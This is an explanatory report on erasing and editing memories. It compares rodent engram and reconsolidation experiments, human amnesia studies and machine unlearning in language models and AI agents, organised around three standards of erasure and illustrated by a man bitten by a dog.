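# Erasing and Editing Memories: What Happens to the Associations, Beliefs and Character Built on Them

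## What a memory leaves behind, and what erasing it could mean

Memory erasure is the deliberate removal of something an agent has learned. Memory editing is broader and also includes changing or weakening what an agent has learned. Neuroscientists study erasure in animals and people, mostly in the hope of treating post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and addiction. Computer scientists study it in artificial neural networks, usually for reasons of privacy, copyright and safety. The difficulty in both fields is that an experience changes an agent in more ways than by giving it something to remember. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines memory as the capacity that lets past experience shape an agent's behaviour, which is broad enough to cover all of these changes.

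Suppose a dog bites a man. A year later, he can still describe the bite. He also tenses when he hears barking, believes the breed is dangerous, crosses the street when he sees a dog ahead, and has become more cautious in general, even about ladders and motorways. If someone could erase only his memory of the bite, which of the other four effects would disappear with it?

Although the man is invented, many of the consequences listed for him have been reported in children bitten by dogs. *Review of psychological effects of dog bites in children* (Westgarth, Provazza and colleagues, 2024) covers 23 studies with 1,894 participants. The most common consequences were PTSD, dog phobia, nightmares, anxiety and avoidance, and some studies found symptoms more than a year later. It remains unclear how common these effects are. One study diagnosed PTSD in 12 of 22 children and another in 19 of 358, and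 nearly all of the 23 were case reports or descriptive studies, often small. The review did not find the belief about the breed or the change of character, though it mentions hypervigilance, which is similar to the change of character.

### Records, associations and dispositions

Three terms help distinguish the man's troubles. A record is the stored content of an experience or a fact, which the agent can recall or someone else can read out. An association is a learned link that makes one thing call up another, whether or not the agent recalls learning it. A disposition is a standing tendency to feel, judge or act in a certain way.

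| What the bite left | What it is | Kind of human memory |
|---|---|---|
| The afternoon itself | Record of an event | Episodic |
| "That breed is dangerous" | Record of a supposed fact | Semantic |
| Tensing at a bark | Association | Conditioned |
| Crossing the street | Disposition to act, built by repetition | Procedural (habit) |
| A more cautious character | Disposition across many situations | No single kind |

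The right-hand column follows a taxonomy from the psychologist Larry Squire, which philosophers have increasingly adopted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It splits memory into declarative memory, which a person can consciously recollect, and nondeclarative memory, which works without awareness. Declarative memory includes episodic memory, which holds events a person has lived through and brings some sense of reliving them, and semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, such as what words mean. Nondeclarative memory includes procedural memory, which covers skills and habits built up through practice, and conditioned memory, which covers responses a person learns to one thing because it occurred together with another, as the barking did with the pain.

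The fear and the record are usually thought to depend on separate but interacting systems in the brain, which is the main reason to think the fear could outlast the record. The belief could outlast it too, just as most people know that Paris is the capital of France but have no idea when they learned it.

The belief also differs from the fear in that it can be true or false. *Stress Effects on Multiple Memory System Interactions* draws this distinction between declarative contents, which represent the world, and nondeclarative contents, which are neither true nor false. The man could learn from bite statistics that he is wrong about the breed, but they couldn't show that his flinch is false. He may come to think that his flinching is out of proportion and still flinch.

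There are reasons, however, not to rely too heavily on the taxonomy. *Challenges and advanced concepts for the assessment of learning and memory* notes that its categories overlap in function and in the brain structures behind them. It also notes that psychologists drew the categories mainly from humans and other primates, so how well they fit mice is open to discussion. This matters because much of the evidence on engrams, the physical traces that store memories in a brain, comes from mice. The taxonomy is even harder to apply to character. A cautious temperament develops from thousands of experiences, and the taxonomy provides no way to determine how much any one of them contributed.

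### Where an artificial agent keeps what it knows

A current AI agent consists of a language model (a neural network that produces text) and software that lets the model use tools and keep notes. Suppose a courier firm uses an agent to plan its rounds, and a driver reports that a dog bit him at 14 Mill Lane. Information about the bite could then be stored in any of four places.

The context is the text the model is currently processing, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the driver's report. As it processes this text, the model computes activations, temporary internal values that carry the report through the network. Software often caches some of them to avoid recomputing them, but in an ordinary session neither the activations nor the context lasts. Anything that has to last goes into an external memory store, a file or database outside the network. The agent writes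 an entry about the dog there, and when someone asks about Mill Lane weeks later, the software searches the store and pastes the entry back into the context. The weights are the numbers in the network that training adjusts, and ordinary use doesn't change them. But if the firm trains the model on a year of drivers' reports, the report of the bite changes a great many weights slightly, as does every other report.

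Surveys count these places differently. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) lists weights, context and external store, while *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a scheme that counts short-lived activations as a separate kind of memory. For erasure, the count matters less than how easily someone can find and remove an item in each place. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared this in *Learning to Remember*. External stores allow explicit deletion, keep versions, and give the strongest support for tracing where an entry came from and logging its removal. Memory inside the network gives the weakest support for audit and deletion, and removing something may require clearing a cache, editing the weights again or retraining. Context windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) to more than 200,000, but, as *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points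 out, a long context offers neither storage across sessions nor any mechanism for deletion and access control.

A model's weights don't hold each training example in a separate row, as a database might. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly locate one example in the weights and delete it. One can instead remove the example from the training data and train a new model.

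The courier agent can also end up with something like the man's belief and habit. Han and colleagues describe agents that store past failures, workflows and skills for reuse, and such an agent might write itself a rule against delivering on foot in Mill Lane. Deleting the entry about the bite would leave that rule in place. The likeness is only functional. Han and colleagues use terms such as "episodic" and "procedural" as design vocabulary, and warn against reading them as evidence that these systems remember the way people do.

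### Three standards of erasure

"He has forgotten the bite" can mean three different things, and the same goes for a machine:

1. The agent cannot recall the item.
2. Nobody can recover the item from the agent, whatever cue, prompt or instrument they use.
3. The agent is as it would have been had it never learned the item. This is counterfactual erasure.

Everyday talk blurs the first two. Even the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines forgetting as the loss of information or the inability to retrieve it, and counts missing cues among the causes. A man who has been unable to recall an afternoon for a year may remember all of it when he smells a wet dog. It is hard to see how anyone could prove that a memory in a living brain meets the second standard, since there is always another cue to try.

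Researchers can try more with neural networks, and items that seemed gone have come back. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on a model that no longer gave certain facts. The researchers added a steering vector to its activations, a fixed set of numbers that pushes the computation in one direction, and some of the facts returned. They had derived the vector from a separate round of unlearning on other material, so that it would not carry the missing facts back in. Random vectors had a smaller and less consistent effect. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that an erased concept can re-emerge when the network trains further on unrelated material, and that the weights then tend to move along the same line as during the erasure, which random drift would not explain well. In both cases the model had at least largely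 met the first standard but failed the second.

If a perfect procedure destroyed the bitten man's record of the afternoon and left everything else as it was, he would sincerely say that no dog had ever bitten him. The procedure would therefore meet the first standard. It would also meet the second, because the record would be gone and no reminder or brain scan could bring it back. But it would fail the third completely, because he would still tense at barking and cross the street. He might be worse off than before, since he could no longer explain to himself why he does these things.

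To meet that standard, the procedure would have to remove the fear, the habit, and whatever part of his caution the bite had caused. It would also have to deal with a year of consequences, such as the friend he stopped visiting because she keeps a terrier. Nobody could say exactly what to aim for, because no unbitten version of him exists for comparison. For a machine-learning model, computer scientists can define the target as the model they would get by retraining without the chosen data, even though retraining is often too expensive.

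*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) sets out a similar scale for language models. At the lowest level, behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the material under normal prompting. At the middle level, the material is weakened inside the network. The top level, "true forgetting", matches the third standard, and the paper calls it an open challenge for large models. The paper also claims that true forgetting would hold against every kind of attacker, including one who can inspect the weights. That claim is too strong if the aim is to keep a piece of information out of everyone's reach. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number, which a model may still produce without ever having seen it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. The third standard also leaves in place what the agent would have learned anyway. If the man's newspaper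 runs a monthly story about attacks by that breed, he would think the breed dangerous even if he had never been bitten, and he would still think so after perfect counterfactual erasure.

How much an agent loses when one experience is erased therefore depends on its other experiences. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, illustrate this with a model that has learned to recognise shapes from many circles and only a few stars. A new model trained without two of the circles and one of the stars still gets the missing circles right, because plenty of others remain, but it gets the missing star wrong. By the same reasoning, erasing the memory of one dog should take less from a man who has known forty than from a man whose only dog was the one that bit him.

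Triantafillou and colleagues call this kind of removal "untraining", and keep "unlearning" for the more ambitious removal of a whole concept or behaviour, including examples that nobody has listed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only the removal of a precisely specified set of examples, judged against a retrained model, which is the older usage. Anyone who reads that a company has "unlearned" something therefore has to find out whether it removed specific examples, removed a whole concept or behaviour, or only stopped the model from answering.

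### Losing the episode and keeping the lesson

Many people who want to be rid of a memory do not want the third standard of erasure. The bitten man might gladly lose the nightmares and his memory of the afternoon, yet still want to know that a strange dog can bite and that he shouldn't reach over its bowl. That wish is sensible. Neuronline's *erasing memories*, from the Society for Neuroscience, points out that many fear memories are adaptive and that people need them to recognise real threats.

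But the wish conflicts with counterfactual erasure. Suppose that before the bite the man thought there was a 30 per cent chance that a strange dog would snap at a hand over its bowl, and that he now puts the chance at 80 per cent. Keeping the lesson means leaving his estimate at 80, but counterfactual erasure has to return it to 30 if nothing else in the year would have changed his mind. Under counterfactual erasure, he can keep only the part of the lesson that he already knew or would have learned elsewhere.

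Yoon and colleagues reach the same conclusion for neural networks. In their example, a developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. Later the developer must remove the data. If the model no longer reproduces the solutions but keeps the improvement, they still influence it. So if a model retrained without the solutions would lack that improvement, unlearning has to remove it too. Yoon and colleagues accept that this is often uncomfortable, and say that a method designed to preserve the improvement may be very useful but doesn't count as unlearning.

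Keeping the lesson without the episode has a drawback even where nobody objects to the lesson's influence, because the belief loses its evidence. The man can no longer ask whether the dog was ill, or whether he had trodden on its tail, so he has less information to use if he wants to revise the belief. Han and colleagues suggest that AI agents should store the time, source and scope of an item along with the item itself, which is the information a lesson lacks once its episode is gone.

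### What would make an edit safe

An edit to a brain or a machine is safe if the target is gone, little else has changed, and someone can check the result and undo the edit.

Whether a memory is gone depends on the standard chosen, and so does what counts as a side effect. If the man asked only to stop recalling the afternoon, losing his wariness of dogs is a side effect, but under the third standard it is part of the intended result. Some damage is unwelcome under every standard. Bogen and colleagues warn that removing a set of facts from the training data can change a model's answers about apparently unrelated facts, in ways nobody can reliably predict. The Neuronline article raises the same worry about the brain, where it is uncertain whether a drug could erase one fear memory and leave the others intact.

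Checking whether a memory has been erased takes more than asking the agent. Yoon and colleagues object to tests that count an item as forgotten when the model fails to give the reference answer, because a model that refuses every question would get a perfect score. A model properly retrained without the data might still get some answers partly right, so the lowest score isn't always the best. They want the model compared with a retrained one, or the closest available substitute, and tested for abilities that the data may have produced. For the man, that would mean playing him a recording of barking as well as asking him about his afternoon.

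Undoing an edit is easy in a memory store that keeps old versions, and fairly easy in a network if the developer saved the earlier weights, but nobody can save a copy of a brain. Even for machines, this last condition conflicts with the first, because the copy that makes an edit reversible still contains whatever the edit removed. If the courier firm is deleting the driver's medical details at his request, keeping them in a backup defeats the purpose. The firm can keep the old version indefinitely if it is only correcting a bad rule about Mill Lane.

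## Erasing memory traces in animal brains

Researchers can produce a simple counterpart of the bitten man's flinch in mice. They play a tone and then give the mouse a mild shock through the floor, and after a few pairings the mouse freezes whenever it hears the tone. Neuroscientists call this fear conditioning, and much of what they know about erasing memories comes from it and from similar tasks with places, levers and sugar water. A mouse cannot describe what it remembers, so researchers have to infer a loss from whether it freezes, whether a reminder brings the freezing back, and how long it takes to relearn the association.

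On the standard account, a memory of this kind lies in the connections between neurons. Neurons that fire together during the shock strengthen their synapses, the junctions through which they signal to each other. This lasting strengthening is called long-term potentiation (LTP), and the neurons that take part are the engram cells for that memory. The crucial engram cells for a feared tone are in the amygdala, and many of those for a feared place are in the hippocampus. Dolgin's *Learning synapses* describes a 2006 experiment in which synaptic activity in the hippocampus of rats increased after a single shock.

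That experiment shows that learning and LTP go together, but not that the memory depends on LTP. Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues came closer to showing that it does, in a study reviewed in *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They made the nerve fibres that carry sound to a rat's amygdala sensitive to light, and taught the rat that stimulation of those fibres meant a shock. A pattern of light pulses that weakens synapses then switched the fear off, and a pattern that strengthens them switched it back on. The fear clearly depended on how strong those synapses were. But after the rats appeared to lose the memory, the researchers could bring it back without another shock.

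A second technique, described in *United states of amnesia* (Ortega-de San Luis and Ryan, 2018), labels the engram cells themselves. A neuron that has just been very active switches on a gene called *c-fos*. Researchers engineer mice in which the switch for this gene also makes the neuron produce a light-sensitive channel, unless the mouse is eating food containing the antibiotic doxycycline. They withdraw the antibiotic for the training session, so only cells active around that time acquire the channel. Later they can make those cells fire by shining light through an optical fibre, and the mouse behaves as if it were back in the place where it received the shock.

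### Stopping the upkeep of synapses

The proteins in a synapse last days, weeks or at most months, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Molecular Bond That Helps Secure Your Memories* (2025), but some memories last decades. Something must keep a strengthened synapse strong as its proteins break down. For years the leading candidate was PKMzeta (PKMζ), an enzyme that stays active once a neuron has made it.

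Pastalkova, Serrano and colleagues (2006), in *Storage of Spatial Information by the Maintenance Mechanism of LTP*, tested it on rats. In their task, active place avoidance, a rat stands on a slowly rotating platform and gets a shock whenever it enters a sector that stays fixed relative to the room, so the rat has to navigate by landmarks in the room. A day after training, the researchers injected the rats' hippocampus with ZIP, a short synthetic protein fragment designed to block PKMzeta. The injection reversed LTP and caused a persistent loss of the memory. *Enhance, delete, incept*, a 2014 review, describes similar results elsewhere in the brain. ZIP in the insula deleted a learned taste aversion, and making the insula overproduce PKMzeta strengthened such aversions.

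In 2013 two groups, led by Robert Messing and Richard Huganir, reported that mice bred without the gene for PKMzeta learned and remembered normally. Worse for the theory, ZIP still disrupted LTP in these mice, so it must have been acting on something other than PKMzeta.

Todd Sacktor, who co-wrote the 2006 study, and his collaborators replied that a closely related enzyme, PKCiota/lambda, takes over when PKMzeta is missing, and that ZIP blocks both enzymes. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial*. They deleted the PKMzeta gene in adult mice and then trained them. A week later, PKMzeta in part of the hippocampus was down to about 25 per cent of its usual level, but the related enzyme was up to about 400 per cent. They then removed both enzymes from the hippocampus of other mice. Within the first training session,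 these mice learned to avoid the shock sector just as well as mice that lacked only PKMzeta, but they didn't retain it from one day to the next. In slices of their brains, LTP faded within one or two hours, whereas in slices that had the related enzyme it lasted the full three hours of recording.

This answers the 2013 objection well, but ZIP is still a poor tool because it blocks more than one enzyme. A more specific method is to separate PKMzeta from KIBRA, a protein that binds to it and holds it at the synapses that learning has strengthened. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory*, did this with two chemically unrelated blockers. Both disrupted established LTP and spatial memory without measurably changing ordinary signalling between neurons. Neither had any effect in mice bred without PKMzeta, whose memories rely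 on the other enzyme, whereas ZIP had affected such mice too.

The bond may also explain how a memory outlives its molecules. André Fenton, another of the researchers, told The Transmitter that the bond protects both proteins from normal breakdown. The group compares the arrangement to the ship of Theseus, which lasted for generations because people kept replacing its worn planks. Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*, estimate that each molecule lasts a few days. They injected one of the blockers, ζ-stat, into five mice that had learned place avoidance nearly four weeks earlier. Two days later, when the drug had cleared, these mice showed no sign of the memory, while five untreated mice still avoided the sector. The researchers think pairs of the two proteins join into larger clusters, which take in new molecules as old ones decay,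 but their evidence for the clusters comes from a mathematical model and from structures predicted by AlphaFold 3.

The memory experiments with KIBRA blockers come from Sacktor's circle of collaborators and used small groups. *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* lists rodent studies in which deleting KIBRA impaired memory and another in which overproducing it did too, so more KIBRA does not always mean better memory. ZIP and the newer drugs also cannot target a single memory. They disrupt a maintenance mechanism that many memories in the same region presumably share, so a rat that forgets the shock sector may well have lost other things that nobody tested.

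### Killing cells and shrinking synapses

Erasing a single memory requires a way to tell its cells from their neighbours. Jin-Hee Han and colleagues (2009), in *Selective Erasure of a Fear Memory*, selected neurons before the memory formed. They raised levels of the protein CREB in a small share of a mouse's amygdala neurons. Extra CREB makes a neuron more likely to join the trace of whatever the animal learns next. They also made those neurons vulnerable to diphtheria toxin, which ordinary mouse cells resist. After the mice had learned to fear a tone, an injection of the toxin killed the selected neurons. The mice stopped freezing at the tone and the fear didn't come back, though they could still learn to fear a tone again. Killing a random portion of amygdala neurons didn't erase the fear.

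Killing the neurons is about as close as animal research has come to the second standard of erasure, under which nobody can recover the item, because no reminder can reactivate a dead cell. But the test was whether mice froze at a tone, and a mouse might have kept some memory of the training chamber in its hippocampus without showing it. Killing neurons also destroys whatever else they helped to store.

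Two later methods leave the cells alive and undo only the recent change in their synapses. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny bumps on a neuron's branches that swell as the synapse strengthens. Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015), in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex*, built a protein that gathers in recently strengthened spines and shrinks them under blue light. After mice had learned a motor skill, shining the light on their motor cortex disrupted that skill. When the protein had marked spines strengthened by a different motor task in the same patch of cortex, the light did not disrupt the first skill. Two skills can therefore share a region but depend on different synapses, so it may be possible to remove one and keep the other.

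Akihiro Goto and colleagues (2021), in *Stepwise synaptic plasticity events drive the early phase of memory consolidation*, added control over timing by using light that cancels LTP only if it arrives soon after the synapse has strengthened. This let them test when the memory needed LTP, and they found three waves. The first, in the hippocampus around the time of learning, made neurons respond specifically to the place where the animal learned. The second, during sleep on the same day, organised those neurons into groups that fire in synchrony. The third, during sleep on the second day, was in the anterior cingulate cortex, at the front of the brain, so a later attempt to erase the memory would have no single site to target.

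All three methods need genetic engineering and a researcher who prepares the brain before the experience or shortly after it. Ortega-de San Luis and Ryan point out that a physician is rarely present when a patient forms the memory, and so usually cannot label the cells.

### Blocking the re-storage of a recalled memory

An older approach uses recall to pick out the memory. In 2000 Karim Nader and colleagues played rats a tone they had learned to fear, once, and then injected the amygdala with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells making new proteins. The rats later froze much less. The drug had no effect without the reminder. *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* (2018) describes the conclusion many researchers drew, that a reminder can make a settled memory unstable, and that the memory then persists only if neurons make new protein to store it again. This re-storage is called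 reconsolidation. Przybyslawski, Roullet and Sara (1999) had already found something similar with a much milder drug. They trained rats in a maze for several days, ran one reminder trial, and gave them propranolol, which blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline. The drug impaired the rats' memory by an amount that depended on when they received it.

Recalling one memory can bring up others linked to it, so if recall opens a memory to disruption, it might open the linked memories too. Jacek Debiec, Valérie Doyère, Karim Nader and Joseph LeDoux (2006) tested this in rats in *Directly reactivated, but not indirectly reactivated, memories undergo reconsolidation in the amygdala*. The rats learned that one cue predicted a shock, and then that a second cue predicted the first, so they feared the second cue only through its link to the first. The researchers presented the second cue and blocked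 protein synthesis in the amygdala. The rats lost their fear of the second cue but kept their fear of the first, although the reminder had presumably reactivated that memory indirectly.

In *Synapse-specific reconsolidation of distinct fear memories in the lateral amygdala* (2007), Doyère and colleagues paired each of two sounds directly with a shock. They played the rats one of the sounds as a reminder and gave them a drug that interferes with re-storage. The next day the rats feared that sound less and the other as much as before. Electrical recordings showed that the amygdala's response had also dropped only for the reminder sound.

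These results suggest that the method is very precise, but its precision seems to depend on the reminder. If researchers remind the animal with the shock or the drug itself, rather than with a cue for it, disruption weakens the response to every cue linked to that outcome. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) note in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that other groups found this for both shocks and drugs of abuse. By analogy, disruption after the bitten man hears a recording of a bark should weaken his fear of barking but not his fear of the clinic where a nurse stitched his hand, while disruption after a second bite could weaken both.

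### Taking the emotion out of a memory

When a rat stops responding after such a treatment, it may have lost the association, or it may still expect the outcome but care less. Tests with a feared tone don't distinguish the two, because freezing could fade for either reason. *Disrupting reconsolidation* (2018) reports an experiment that does, using a difference between individual rats. A lever slides into the cage shortly before food arrives in a tray, and every rat learns that the lever predicts food. Some rats, called goal-trackers, go to the tray and wait. Others, called sign-trackers, are drawn to the lever itself, although touching it earns them nothing.

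The researchers gave rats propranolol after a reminder of the lever. Sign-tracking weakened, and the lever triggered less activity in brain circuits for motivation. But sign-trackers still turned towards the lever when it appeared, and goal-trackers still went to the tray. The researchers concluded that the drug had reduced the lever's emotional and motivational pull but left intact the rats' knowledge that food follows it. In this report's terms, the rats kept the association as a prediction but lost much of the disposition built on it.

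*Effects of Propranolol, a β-noradrenergic Antagonist, on Memory Consolidation and Reconsolidation* (2016) reports a similar split in mice, in which the drug seemed to change the emotional side of a memory but not the memory of the place. Other results conflict with this. *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings*, a 2013 review, cites two earlier rat studies in which propranolol did not reduce approach to a cue but another drug, MK-801, did. *Influence of early stress on memory reconsolidation* (2018) compared 11 treated animals with 10 controls and found no effect on fear of either a place or a tone. The lever experiment therefore shows that a drug can separate the pull of a cue from knowledge of what it predicts, but propranolol may not do so every time.

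The timing of the drug also matters. In *Systemic propranolol acts centrally to reduce conditioned fear in rats*, rats received propranolol shortly before a test, with no attempt to disrupt re-storage. They froze less than half as much as usual from the first tone, and they learned and retained extinction normally. Propranolol can make a rat much calmer while leaving its fear memory intact, so a useful test of erasure has to wait until the drug has worn off.

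Roger Redondo and colleagues (2014) went further and reversed the emotion attached to a memory. In *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, they labelled the cells that were active while male mice received shocks in a particular place. Activating those cells with light made the mice avoid the part of a new box where the light came on. The researchers then reactivated the cells while the mice had the pleasant experience of spending time with females. Afterwards the mice sought out the part of the box where the light came on. Cells labelled during a pleasant experience likewise came to drive avoidance after the researchers activated them during shocks.

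The switch worked for cells in the hippocampus but failed for cells in the amygdala. This fits the idea that the hippocampal cells represent the place, with no fixed feeling attached, and their connections to the amygdala supply the feeling. The procedure does not remove the memory. If it works as it appears to, the mouse still remembers the place but responds to it in the opposite way. However, the test measured where a mouse chose to spend its time while a light drove its neurons, so it does not directly show how the mouse would feel on walking back into the original chamber.

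### Amnesia that light can reverse

Anisomycin, the drug that Nader's group gave after a reminder, also causes amnesia when an animal gets it straight after training. *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, by Tomás Ryan and colleagues (2015), tested the long-held assumption that this happens because the memory never formed properly. The researchers labelled the engram cells, those active while mice learned to fear a place, and then gave anisomycin. The mice didn't freeze when returned to that place, but they did freeze when light made the labelled cells fire, and the response was specific to that place. Ortega-de San Luis and Ryan describe the same result in mice bred to develop signs of Alzheimer's disease, which could not recall a place normally but did so when researchers stimulated the engram cells.

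A mouse that doesn't freeze at the original place meets the first standard of erasure, since it cannot recall the memory, but not the second, since someone with the right instrument can still recover it. Ryan's group also found that anisomycin had prevented the usual strengthening of synapses between engram cells. They think the pattern of which cells connect with which can hold the information, but an ordinary cue can retrieve it only if the synapses are strong.

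Gisquet-Verrier (2022), in *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?*, thinks this concession is too small. She argues that if a mouse can show a memory whose synapses never strengthened, the memory isn't stored in strengthened synapses. She compares synapses to muscles, which grow with exercise and may reproduce a movement when stimulated, but whose fibres don't contain a record of it. On her view, drugs such as anisomycin put the animal in an unusual internal state during or after training, and it later fails to recall because it is no longer in that state. Her best evidence is that a second dose of the amnesic drug, shortly before the test, brings the memory back. If the first dose had destroyed the memory, a second dose of a drug that blocks protein synthesis shouldn't be able to restore it.

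Her objection is strong against any claim of erasure that rests on a drug and a single test, including many of the reconsolidation studies. It's weaker against the claim that synapses matter to memory at all. Hayashi-Takagi's mice lost a skill when light shrank particular spines, and light doesn't obviously create a drug state that the mouse could return to. The double-knockout mice are harder to assess because they might have failed to keep the memory of the shock sector for more than a day, or kept it but been unable to retrieve it, and testing their avoidance can't distinguish the two.

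Ordinary forgetting may be reversible too. In *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*, O'Leary, Bruckner and colleagues (2024) let mice explore two objects and later swapped one for a new object. A mouse that remembers the old object spends longer with the new one. The mice did this a day after training, but after two weeks they divided their time about equally. The number of labelled engram cells had not changed, but fewer of them became active during the test, and they had fewer spines. Some of the mice that had forgotten received three minutes of light stimulation of their engram cells just before the test, and they again preferred the new object. The groups had roughly ten mice each, and the difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.04).

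A reminder worked at least as well. Five mice that spent five minutes with the original objects an hour before the test also recovered their preference. The researchers checked that the mice had not simply learned the objects again by showing that five minutes was too short for untrained mice to form a memory that lasted the hour. Mice that lived in cages with toys and other things to explore still remembered after two weeks without any help. O'Leary and colleagues suggest that forgetting is partly a kind of learning, in which the brain makes a memory harder to reach when experience indicates that it no longer matters.

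### Why extinguished responses return

Extinction is the oldest way to remove a learned fear, and the basis of exposure therapy for people. The researcher plays the tone repeatedly without a shock until the mouse stops freezing. The memory is still there, and researchers can show this without light or drugs. Guo and colleagues list three ways the fear comes back: after time has passed (spontaneous recovery), after the animal encounters the frightening stimulus again (reinstatement), and on return to the place where it first learned the fear (renewal). The animal also relearns the fear much faster than it first learned it, which is a fourth sign that the memory survived.

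The usual explanation is that extinction creates a second memory. Vaverková, Milton and Merlo (2020), in *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence*, describe this second memory as inhibitory, meaning that it keeps the original from showing in behaviour. The animal has learned both that the tone means a shock and that it doesn't, and time or a change of place can determine which memory it acts on.

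Researchers have tried to time extinction so that it changes the original fear memory. Guo and colleagues report that in rats, extinction within an hour of learning left almost no spontaneous recovery, reinstatement or renewal. Marie Monfils and colleagues (2009) got the same result a day after learning by playing the tone once, waiting between ten minutes and an hour, and then beginning extinction. The single tone was meant to open the memory to change. Later attempts have produced mixed results. A preregistered replication in rats cast doubt on the method, and in mice it worked on one-day-old fear memories but not thirty-day-old ones. Jeong and colleagues suggest that when the method works, the unusual gap between the first tone and the rest may make the animal treat the session as a new situation. The original fear would then remain, tied to the old situation.

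### Outcomes without their cues

Jeong and colleagues propose that standard extinction fails because it presents the wrong half of the pairing. On their theory, an animal stores how often the outcome has had the cue before it, and works out from that how likely the outcome is to follow. If *P*(cue ← reward) is the share of rewards that the cue preceded, and *P*(cue → reward) is the chance that a reward follows the cue, Bayes' rule connects them:

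*P*(cue → reward) = *P*(cue ← reward) × *P*(reward) / *P*(cue)

Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones and gets 10 rewards, each just after a tone. The stored share of rewards that followed a tone is 10 out of 10, or 100 per cent. The ratio of rewards to tones is 10/100, so the mouse expects a reward after 10 per cent of tones. During standard extinction, the tones continue and the rewards stop. The ratio falls to zero, and so does the expectation. But the stored share stays at 100 per cent, because the mouse updates it only when a reward arrives. As soon as rewards return, the ratio and the old behaviour recover. The stored share falls only if the mouse gets rewards that don't follow a tone, a procedure Jeong and colleagues call retrospective extinction.

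Researchers trained mice to expect sugar water half the time after either of two tones, A and B, and the mice licked in anticipation. Different groups then received different treatments for tone A. Finally, the researchers restored the original rule and measured how quickly the licking returned.

| What the mice experienced after training | How they relearned tone A |
|---|---|
| Tone A without sugar, and nothing else | Within a few trials, faster than the first time |
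| Tone A without sugar, mixed with tone B and its sugar | About as slowly as the first time; 7 of 19 never did |
| Five days of tone A without sugar, then days of tone B and its sugar | No faster than the first time |
| Tone A without sugar, then sugar with no tone before it | Slowly, and tone B slowly too |
| The mixed treatment, with dopamine neurons suppressed after each reward | Fast |

The row with separate days is the most informative. In a rival family of theories, the animal sorts its experience into hidden contexts, and extinction spares a memory when the animal decides it has entered a new one. If so, the five days of tone A alone should have protected the memory from the sugar that followed tone B days later. Yet those mice relearned tone A slowly. The dopamine result supports the other half of the proposal, because the mice drank the sugar normally while light suppressed their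 dopamine neurons, but the sugar no longer weakened the link with tone A.

The effect extended beyond sugar. Mice given alcohol at unpredictable times, or shocks without a warning tone, were slow to regain their response to the cue. In rats with two kinds of reward, unsignalled rewards of one kind weakened only the response to that kind's cue. In preliminary human data from Jeong and colleagues, recreational cocaine users who took the drug in a hospital research unit later reported using less of it. That finding relies on self-reports and needs a controlled trial. The animal results come from a January 2026 preprint, and other laboratories have yet to repeat them.

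Whether "erasure" is the right word depends on the standard. Relearning no faster than the first time fits counterfactual erasure, since a mouse that had never heard tone A would also have to learn the link from nothing. But the groups included only mice that had learned the task at the start, so a mouse restored to its original state should have been able to learn it again, and 7 of 19 did not. Jeong and colleagues suggest that those mice were hesitant to act on the link because they had already unlearned it once. If so, the procedure left them with a disposition that they did not have before training.

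As a treatment, the method has a drawback, because it works only if the outcome happens again. The bitten man would need more bites, from dogs that had not barked first. On this theory, the association would also move rather than disappear. The man would associate the bite with whatever now came before it, and an addict would associate the drug with the clinic where a nurse administered it. Jeong and colleagues suggest deliberately moving the association to cues that the patient will rarely meet. As an alternative, they tried suppressing part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, for five seconds after each reward while mice relearned an extinguished cue. This slowed relearning, but only while the suppression continued.

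## What people keep when a memory is lost, blunted or discredited

People can report what they remember, expect and believe, so researchers can compare a memory with its effects more directly in humans than in animals. But they cannot label or kill a volunteer's engram cells, so they use less precise methods. They have studied patients whose brain damage stops them from forming or recalling memories, given volunteers propranolol to weaken the fear attached to a memory, and convinced students of a claim before admitting that they had invented the evidence.

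### Losing the record

The oldest evidence is an anecdote from the early twentieth century. The Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and pricked a woman with amnesia as he shook her hand. According to *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, she was later reluctant to shake his hand but had no specific recollection of the prick. If so, she kept the association without remembering the event that created it. But this was only one patient, we don't know how willing she would have been to shake his hand if he hadn't pricked her, and modern writers can only presume that the damage was in her hippocampus.

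*Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge* (Bechara, Tranel and colleagues, 1995) tested the same idea under controlled conditions in three patients. Each patient saw or heard several stimuli, some of which were paired with a startling one. A healthy person soon responds to the paired stimuli automatically, for example by sweating slightly, and can also say which ones they were. A patient with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain developed the automatic response but did not learn which stimuli had been paired. A patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides learned which ones had been paired but developed no response to them. The third patient, who had damage to both structures, neither developed the response nor learned the pairings.

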